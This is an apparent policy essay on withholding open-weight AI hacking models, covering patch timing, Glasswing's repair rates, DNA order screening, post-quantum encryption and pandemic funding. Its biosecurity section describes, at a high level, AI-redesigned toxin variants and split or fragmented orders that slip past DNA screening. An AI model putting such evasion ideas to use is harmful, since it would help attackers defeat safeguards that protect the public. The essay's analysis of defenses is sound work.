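To estimate what weekly updates achieve, suppose fixes appear in public code at random times and reach users in the next scheduled update. If updates come every *T* days and attackers need *a* days to build an exploit, a fix that waits *w* days exposes users for *w* − *a* days, or not at all if *w* is less than *a*. When *a* is less than *T*, the average exposure over all waits from 0 to *T* is (*T* − *a*)²/(2*T*) days.

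| Time attackers need | Average exposure, updates every four weeks | Average exposure, weekly updates | Average exposure, daily updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.5 days | None | None |
| 2 days | 12.1 days | 1.8 days | None |
| 12 hours | 13.5 days | 3.0 days | 0.1 days |

If AI cuts the time attackers need from two weeks to two days, a browser with four-weekly updates exposes its users for more than three times as long. Switching to weekly updates brings the exposure below its original level. The calculation leaves out the time people take to install an update, and any fix that misses the next one. Still, it explains why Ament and colleagues think a weekly schedule might not be fast enough, and why they also advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship.

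A browser maker can speed up its updates without knowing which flaws attackers will choose or which model they will use. Barth and colleagues' reactive defender needs this kind of general preparation before the first attack.

### Microsoft's October and the flood of flaws

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credits language models for the volume, which suggests that it fixed more flaws because its tools and other people's were finding more. The fixes came soon after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which appears to support the objection. But if Microsoft took about 52 days to fix each flaw, the average for Project Zero's reports in 2021, it learned of many of October's flaws in August, before the open weights could have caused much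 harm.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 security flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Most of these flaws are old mistakes that someone has now found and reported, so the count reflects defensive work as well as danger. The annual total does not show how much of that work was done before late August.

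The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws, or roughly 1,400 instead of 700. Attackers may also exploit some of the newest flaws later. The figures are therefore compatible with the forecast in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) that attackers would exploit more known but unrepaired flaws in the months after April. They don't show which attackers used AI, or which model.

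### Lambert's claim that an open-weight Mythos would have been fine

Lambert had been arguing since April that people exaggerated the danger. His Interconnects blog post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* responds to fears that digital infrastructure would not be ready when an open-weight model caught up with Mythos. He estimated that running such a model with eight trillion parameters would take about a hundred specialised chips and $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could use it than could download it. He also welcomed the usual delay before open models catch up, and asked how much of the most important software people could clean up in a few months of private access to Mythos. That is very close to the question behind a readiness condition. He admitted that hacking might be a point past which releasing weights became "morally grey", but thought it too soon to stop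 progress in open models.

The cost was a weaker barrier than he had expected. Published figures for GLM-5.3's size range from 320 billion to 700 billion parameters, less than a tenth of what he had assumed.

On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert went further and wrote that "the world would have been more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents in that case, but he accused the leading opponents of open weights of predicting harm on a scale never seen before, and thought the evidence was going against them. Blanco notes that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by that date.

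Critics replied that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert answered with quotations from April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos, and Anthropic had written that the fallout could be severe if such capabilities spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, though Lambert considered his prediction more reasonable.

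A rush of disclosures of critical flaws followed, including some in GitLab, which many programmers use to store and manage code. People began to call this rush "Black October". Reports of successful hacks also increased. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* on 25 October, Lambert (2026) and his co-host Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong, and why security experts talked about recent events so differently from AI experts.

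Five days later, Lambert largely stood by his argument but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what he expected. He now thought the software industry would have to change how it works, at great expense. He said "fine" suited people who already expected a difficult period but understated the problem to everyone else. He also gave more credit to those in the safety community who had spoken of a new era of instability. But he noted that the Firefox exploit was only one step in an attack, and he took a report that emergency security teams were under strain as a sign that "the system" was working.

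The lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 only weakly supports his original claim. An attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with a provider, so investigators may never learn which model the attacker used. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Tech.co that an attacker could operate GLM-5.2 with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and defenders had a head start in September that they would not have had in April.

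His observation also counts against the objection. If GLM-5.3 did little visible damage in its first month, attacks with it cannot explain what defenders did that month. Any remaining evidence for the objection would have to come from October onward, when reported hacks rose and companies brought in more people to deal with them.

### Announcements, better tools and fear of open weights

Before late August, Glasswing's partners had found thousands of flaws, Google had announced a faster schedule for Chrome, and CISA had changed its rules. These actions refute the strict claim that defenders do nothing until the weights of a dangerous model are public.

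Glasswing began in April, and Google had been building its AI systems since 2023, so neither was a response to the weights of GLM-5.2, which became downloadable in June. Someone who holds the strict claim could still answer that those weights prompted the July work. But if a weaker model's weights are enough to get defenders moving, a developer can keep the strongest model private without delaying them, and the argument against withholding fails. Attacks can also get defenders moving. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, according to Axios, researchers found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, and an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face in July. Defenders therefore had real incidents to react to while the weights of GLM-5.3 were still private.

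The cause of the earlier work is much harder to identify. Anthropic's announcement, access to better tools and fear of future open-weight models all encouraged it, often at the same organisations. Google said it acted because of both what its engineers could now find and what attackers might do. Glasswing's partners received a warning and a tool on the same day. Even an organisation that kept careful records of its decisions might not be able to separate the effect of the warning from that of the tool.

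Fear of open weights complicates the case for withholding. Anthropic justified Glasswing by saying that others would soon have similar models, and Uren wanted governments to act for the same reason. If governments had credibly banned open-weight models of this kind forever, some defenders might have felt less urgency. So the events of 2026 support a delay with an expected end better than an indefinite one.

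The weaker claim, that defenses improve *faster* after circulation, fits the autumn quite well. Microsoft's record and the rush of disclosures came after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and Mozilla's repair resulted directly from a test with those weights. But closed models were improving too, and more people were using them to look for flaws. A fair test would compare how quickly software makers repaired similar flaws before and after late August. Microsoft's monthly total and VulnCheck's yearly count are not enough to make that comparison.

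The best evidence for the claim that defenses improve *mostly* after circulation is how few repairs followed Glasswing's discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. Seven months after the programme began, the list marked 217 flaws as fixed and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have made repairs that the list did not yet show.

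Lack of urgency is one possible explanation. Another is that volunteers and small teams cannot handle thousands of reports at once. If so, publishing the weights would have brought them more reports and more attackers but no more time. The list does not show which explanation is right. Either way, a readiness condition that required most of these flaws to be fixed would still not have been met in November, more than two months after Z.ai published a comparable model.

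## Defenses that can be built before the threat arrives

Repairing the flaws that Glasswing's partners found would have required a very large number of software projects to cooperate. Biology can be easier to defend in this respect. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus or toxin from a written sequence needs the DNA, and laboratories often order theirs from specialised companies. Those companies can check the orders, and many have done so for about twenty years, although hardly anyone has tried to misuse their products. This screening is the best reply to the objection, because it shows that defenders can prepare before they see an attack if they know what an attacker needs and who sells it.

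In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel list stricter screening of DNA orders among the preparations that should accompany open models.

### How suppliers check an order

Customers can order DNA by typing a sequence into a computer, and a vial of it arrives in the mail. According to *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), some companies charge 7 to 9 cents per base pair, or letter of the genetic code, so a gene of 1,500 letters costs between $105 and $135.

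Before making DNA, a supplier that screens its orders uses software to compare the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the comparison covers both the DNA and the protein it encodes. The protein comparison matters because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Under the usual rule, which *Beyond sequence similarity* calls "Best Match", the software flags an order if the closest match in a comprehensive database is a sequence of concern. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is real and whether the stated purpose makes sense.

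None of this requires a previous attack. Biologists know which natural pathogens and toxins are dangerous from studying the diseases and poisonings they cause, and governments already list the ones they control. Software defenders, by contrast, often have to learn from attackers which flaws matter.

In Garcia de Jesus's *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience says that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. So the industry built its defense with almost no attacks to learn from, and for the same reason, nobody knows how well it would work against a determined adversary.

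Screening requires staff time as well as software. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, the standard tool for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a similarity to a sequence of concern. If a supplier relied on BLAST alone, its staff would have to review many harmless orders.

### AI-designed toxins and the patch

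Someone could evade matching against known sequences by redesigning a toxin until the software no longer recognised it. In autumn 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began to worry that open-source AI tools for designing proteins would make this possible. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how he and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used such tools to generate thousands of variants of the poison ricin. The tools rewrote much of the protein's sequence while trying to keep its shape and the parts that make it work, much as a person can paraphrase a sentence without changing its meaning. Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, helped test the variants, which the existing filters did not detect.

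Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues then organised a larger test and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. They redesigned 72 controlled proteins and produced more than 70,000 DNA sequences, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The screening software often caught the natural toxins but missed many of the variants, and in some cases it missed every ricin variant. The team spent ten months developing a patch and distributing it to DNA suppliers worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. The patched software flagged about 97% of the variants.

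The remaining 3% matters more if an attacker can try repeatedly. If someone orders ten variants and the software has an independent 3% chance of missing each, there is a 26% chance that it misses at least one. But the software will almost certainly flag at least one of the others, and the supplier can then investigate the customer and stop the whole order. This fails if the supplier doesn't investigate, or if the attacker can go to another supplier that doesn't know about the first attempt.

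The study took place entirely on computers, so it did not show that any of the variants would be poisonous. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools might not be able to change a protein enough for patched software to miss it while preserving the protein's function.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, also tested whether cutting the redesigned sequences into short pieces would defeat the patched software. They cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments. Two of the four tools reliably recognised sequences from fragments of only 50 nucleotides (single letters of DNA) without further changes, and the other two did better after an update. However, at least three of the four tools had already flagged each of these sequences when whole, so the test provides little evidence about sequences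 that the software misses even in one piece. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell screening software or DNA, although the paper openly discusses the limits of screening. It warns that better design tools could make the present method ineffective, and that no replacement is ready for use.

In this case, defenders found and repaired the weakness before any known misuse, which is strong evidence against the claim that they need attacks to learn where to work. But the design tools were already open source, so the case does not refute the claim that defenses improve only after a capability circulates. However, the experiment needed only access to the tools, and the developer of a withheld model could have given the same team that access.

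### Why a mandate creates demand

Screening mostly benefits the public, but the supplier pays for it. Suppose a supplier charges $100 for an order, makes a profit of $5, and would have to spend $2 to screen it. If it absorbs the cost, its profit falls by 40%. If it charges $102, some customers will switch to a supplier that doesn't screen. If the law requires every supplier to screen, they can all charge $102 without losing business to a less careful rival. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that responsible companies have in fact had to compete with others that skip the safeguards. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole US market.

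*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that a mandate would probably make screening more cost-effective through economies of scale. It also notes that many companies already find screening cheap enough to do voluntarily.

Universal screening is much more valuable than screening by most suppliers, because a malicious customer may seek out those that don't screen. If 80% of suppliers screen, a malicious customer who picks one at random has a 20% chance of avoiding the check, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can always avoid it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) therefore sets two goals for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and a malicious person should not be able to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through. A law that covered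 every supplier would make the second goal much less important.

### The law in late 2026

No US federal law yet requires all DNA suppliers to screen. Instead, in April 2024, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the White House science office (OSTP), directed agencies that fund research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow its rules. Suppliers largely certified their own compliance. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the framework called for them to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, with a stricter requirement due in October 2026.

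A change of government overtook that requirement. An executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the US health department. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline, so for a year and a half suppliers knew that the rules would change but did not know how.

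The new policy is considerably stronger. Suppliers that want to sell to federally funded life scientists must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener verified by NIST, the US standards agency. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screeners also report to federal authorities, which should make it harder for someone to try one supplier after another unnoticed. The policy covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, a new machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

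It leaves out anyone who buys with private money. Suppliers may screen those customers too, but a supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Legitimate researchers need this list, but a malicious private buyer can also use it to see which companies are not on it, contrary to the goal that Monrad and colleagues set.

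Biosecurity experts have pointed out other gaps. In Wang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could split an order of short pieces among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules do not apply to benchtop machines already in use and that people can modify existing DNA without ordering a new sequence. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

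Congress could extend the duty to private sales. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill by a Republican and a Democratic senator, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. Its main requirement is to screen both orders and customers, according to Bergeson and Hutton's summary, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill has the same aim, and GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June, called for mandatory screening. In mid-November, NTI was asking Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next two-year term.

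The EU's proposed Biotech Act would cover private buyers too. In its proposal, the European Commission notes that member states have different screening rules or none. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and benchtop machines. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed the act as a legislative proposal in April.

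Britain relies on the voluntary *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which the government published in October 2024 for everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in the country. The government has said that wider access to the technology may bring "a small increase in biosecurity risk", which may explain why it chose guidance over a legal duty. By August 2026, ministers were considering legislation because AI had made them more concerned, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). In October, the government announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen biological defenses, with up to £300 million in public money and company commitments (Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026)).

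Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without any treaty, because they want to keep their access to the US market. That would help more in countries whose suppliers sell to American laboratories than in countries whose suppliers sell only at home.

### Encryption ahead of quantum computers

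The other leading example comes from cryptography. When a browser connects to a secure website, the browser and the site first agree on a secret key. The usual methods are safe because ordinary computers cannot solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve them. Nobody is known to have built one large enough, but companies and governments have already started to replace the vulnerable methods.

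In 2016, NIST asked cryptographers for methods that could withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it published its first three standards in August 2024. Chrome and other browsers turned on quantum-resistant key agreement by default. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, reported that this method protected 38% of the human web traffic it saw in March 2025 and more than half by the end of October.

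Governments have also set dates for the change. A NIST draft from November 2024 would discourage the most common old methods after 2030 and forbid them in federal standards after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to identify by 2028 what they need to change, finish the most important changes by 2031 and complete the rest by 2035. The EU's roadmap calls on member states to start by the end of 2026 and protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030. The US National Security Agency requires most new equipment for national security systems to support the new methods from January 2027, so manufacturers that want to sell equipment for those systems must prepare now.

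This is only a partial exception to the objection, though, because one kind of attack can begin before the quantum computer exists. A spy agency can record encrypted messages today and read them once it has the machine, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until someone has a quantum computer that can break it. Some secrets will be exposed if

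x + y > z

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 10 years, a hospital needs 8 years to change its systems, and a machine that can break its current encryption arrives in 15 years. Records that the hospital sends in year 6 should stay secret until year 16, but a spy who kept a copy can read them in year 15. All records sent between years 5 and 8 are at risk. If the hospital waits five years before starting, the vulnerable period grows from three years to eight.

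The order in which the new methods have spread fits this explanation. Digital signatures, which prove that a website or a software update is genuine, are also vulnerable to quantum computers. But attackers gain no similar benefit from recording old signatures, because they cannot use a future machine to forge a signature in the past. Websites had barely begun to replace the vulnerable signatures by late 2025. A supporter of the objection could conclude that defenders hurried only where an attack might already be under way.

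The difference also exists because the new signatures are much larger and require changes by the organisations that issue website certificates. A few browser makers and network companies, by contrast, could switch on the new key agreement for a large part of the web. Even so, defenders acted on a mathematical proof and a forecast, without having seen a quantum computer decrypt a message. They also had thirty years between Shor's result and NIST's standards. With AI hacking models, the gap between the best closed model and an open-weight equivalent has been months.

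### Twenty years of voluntary screening

The history of DNA screening also partly supports the objection. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes it as "a progression of reactive steps". In 2002, scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, and private organisations began to consider how to prevent misuse. By the mid-2000s, these organisations had developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. More than two decades after the poliovirus experiment, the United States still did not require every supplier to screen orders.

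But a laboratory demonstration started this work, and nobody had used synthetic poliovirus as a weapon. The demonstration may not have been the only cause, since the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans, may have made people more receptive to the warning. Still, the case fits the claim that defenses improve after a capability is *demonstrated*, and that claim is compatible with withholding a model's weights.

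The delay in making screening compulsory gives the objection more support. Hopkins attributes the recent political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, support from industry, and incidents related to biosecurity. Growing worry about AI also contributed. So the voluntary system began without an attack to prompt it, but the stronger rules came after people had seen AI become more capable, both in hosted models and in tools that anyone could download.

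A readiness condition requiring full legal coverage could therefore have kept a model closed for many years, while one requiring suppliers to install an existing software patch might have delayed its release by less than a year.

### Money for pandemics

An outbreak makes the need for defense obvious, and governments usually respond by funding it, but they have been much worse at keeping up the funding.

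After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, the US government greatly expanded its support for emergency preparedness in state and local health departments. The main programme received about $940 million in 2002. By 2020, when COVID arrived, its budget had fallen 28%, to about $675 million, before adjusting for inflation. A similar programme for hospitals shrank from about $515 million in 2004 to $276 million in 2020.

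Later outbreaks produced the same rush. Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding for Ebola in December 2014, several months after the epidemic had become an international crisis. When Zika spread in 2016, President Obama asked for $1.9 billion in February, and Congress provided $1.1 billion in September. After COVID, the Biden administration asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not enact the plan. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although the technology had produced some of the most successful COVID vaccines.

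These figures support premise 1, since governments spent most readily once people were falling ill. They also weaken the objection, because pandemics should be one of the clearest examples if exposure to danger reliably built durable defenses. The funding increase after 2001 followed a biological attack but did not last, and Congress did not fund preparations for the next emergency even after COVID killed millions of people.

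Some of the cuts may have been sensible. Equipment and training can cost more to set up than to maintain, and the mRNA decision reflected officials' distrust of the technology as well as fading concern about pandemics. But preparations also decay. The national stockpile once held about 20 million doses of a smallpox vaccine that also protects people from mpox. When mpox began spreading in the United States in 2022, nearly all of them had expired, and only about 2,400 doses in the country were ready for use.

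### When advance defense is feasible

In the successful cases, defenders could predict the form of the attack, a few operators controlled a point that it had to pass through, and the defense was cheap compared with what it protected. Somebody was also legally required to provide the defense or willing to pay for it. The table compares these cases with some less successful ones.

| Defense | Predictable attack | Few operators | Modest cost | Duty or paying buyer | Outcome |
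|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Mostly | Fairly few | Yes | Partly | Many suppliers screen, but gaps remain |
| New key agreement on the web | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large technology companies paid | More than half of Cloudflare's human traffic by late 2025 |
| Repairing flaws found through Glasswing | Yes, once reported | No | Not for small teams | Rarely | About 4% marked as fixed after seven months |
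| Replacing bank voiceprints | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | No | Several large institutions kept them |
| Vaccines against an unknown disease | No | Fairly few | No | Mainly during outbreaks | Funding rises and falls |

The table has too few cases to show which condition matters most. The voiceprint case suggests that knowing about a threat and controlling the defense are not enough if nobody demands a change. DNA screening suggests that some companies will adopt a cheap defense without a mandate because they care about their reputation or the public good. Those companies may then ask for a mandate so that their competitors have to pay for the defense too.

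When the form of an attack can't be predicted, general defenses can sometimes replace specific ones. Better ventilation and stocks of protective masks would help against many airborne diseases. Gronvall wants more money for vaccine development and hospital preparedness alongside DNA screening, since these would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate. However, general defenses cost far more than screening DNA orders, and no single operator can supply them.

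A developer could use these conditions to set a readiness requirement that defenders can realistically meet. For example, the requirement might be that suppliers use patched screening software, but not that every hospital be ready for an unknown pandemic. The hospitals' lack of preparation could still be a reason to withhold a sufficiently dangerous model, but the developer should then expect to withhold it for a very long time.

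### Paying for vaccines in advance

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product if someone succeeds in making it. It gives a company a customer before the emergency that would normally create demand.

Suppose a vaccine costs $200 million to develop and would earn its developer $1 billion if a particular outbreak occurred. If the outbreak has a 10% chance of occurring, the company expects to earn only $100 million and will not develop the vaccine. If a government promised another $120 million on delivery, whether or not the outbreak happened, the expected income would rise to $220 million, enough to cover the cost if development were certain to succeed. If the vaccine would prevent $10 billion in losses during an outbreak, its expected benefit to society is $1 billion.

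The best-known real commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in young children. In a scheme that began in 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidise the vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers that agreed to supply them at a low long-term price received a higher price for their first doses. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that about 150 million children had received the vaccines, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than for a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment.

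That comparison is encouraging but not a controlled experiment, because the two vaccines differed in other ways. Also, the disease was already killing children, and manufacturers had done much of the research before the scheme began. The comparison therefore shows that a promised payment can expand production, but provides less evidence about whether it can create an entirely new defense.

Project BioShield is closer to a defense built before the threat arrives. The US Congress created it in 2004 with $5.6 billion to buy medicines and vaccines against biological and other unconventional weapons. One of its first large contracts promised VaxGen $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The government cancelled the contract in 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a trial. The program did better with the smallpox vaccine that later protected people from mpox.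 A commitment to buy a product can evidently get it made without an outbreak, but somebody has to keep paying for replacements as the stock expires.

Governments could make similar promises for defenses against AI misuse. They might pay maintainers a fixed amount for each serious flaw repaired, or guarantee sales of a screening method that recognises dangerous proteins by their function. The promises would have to be believable, because a company that has watched pandemic budgets shrink may doubt that the money will still be there when its product is ready.

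### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. In the earlier illustration of waiting, protection cost 1 million and the company thought a threat was 20% likely to be real. Suppose the first attack would cause losses of 10 million, but the company would bear only a fifth of them. Its expected cost if it waits is 0.2 × (2 + 1), or 0.6 million, which is less than the 1 million it would spend on protection now, so it does not invest. If the law makes it pay for all the losses, the expected cost of waiting rises to 0.2 × (10 + 1), or 2.2 million, and investing now becomes cheaper.

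Liability leads companies to build defenses early mainly where the first attack would be very damaging, since even a fully liable company does better to wait if its first loss would be small. Companies also cannot pay more than they own. A small DNA supplier whose product caused a pandemic would go bankrupt after paying a tiny share of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot replace a duty to screen.

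Payment cards provide some evidence that setting a future date for liability can get companies to adopt defenses. In 2011, Visa announced that from October 2015, American shops without chip readers would generally become liable for counterfeit fraud that a reader could have prevented. Visa later reported that by December 2018, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 76% at shops that had installed the readers. The announcement came two years before the breach at Target, which may help explain why Target described its investment in chip cards as previously planned. But counterfeit cards were already a familiar crime in 2011, so the case shows that shifting liability changes behavior but not that it prepares companies for new threats. The EU will try this approach more widely with its revised product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

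Insurance can give a company a financial reason to improve its security before an attack, because insurers can charge less for good security or refuse to cover companies that lack it. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began to require safeguards such as a second proof of identity at login. They were reacting to attacks, but the requirements also applied to new customers that had never been attacked. The evidence that this improves security is limited. The London think tank RUSI concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had so far done less to improve security practices than governments and businesses had hoped.

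Insurers are also least willing to cover the largest threats. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude certain catastrophic attacks backed by states. Insurers also normally set prices from past claims. An insurer could refuse to cover a DNA supplier that does not screen its orders, but with almost no attempted misuse on record, it would have to guess how much to charge for the risk.
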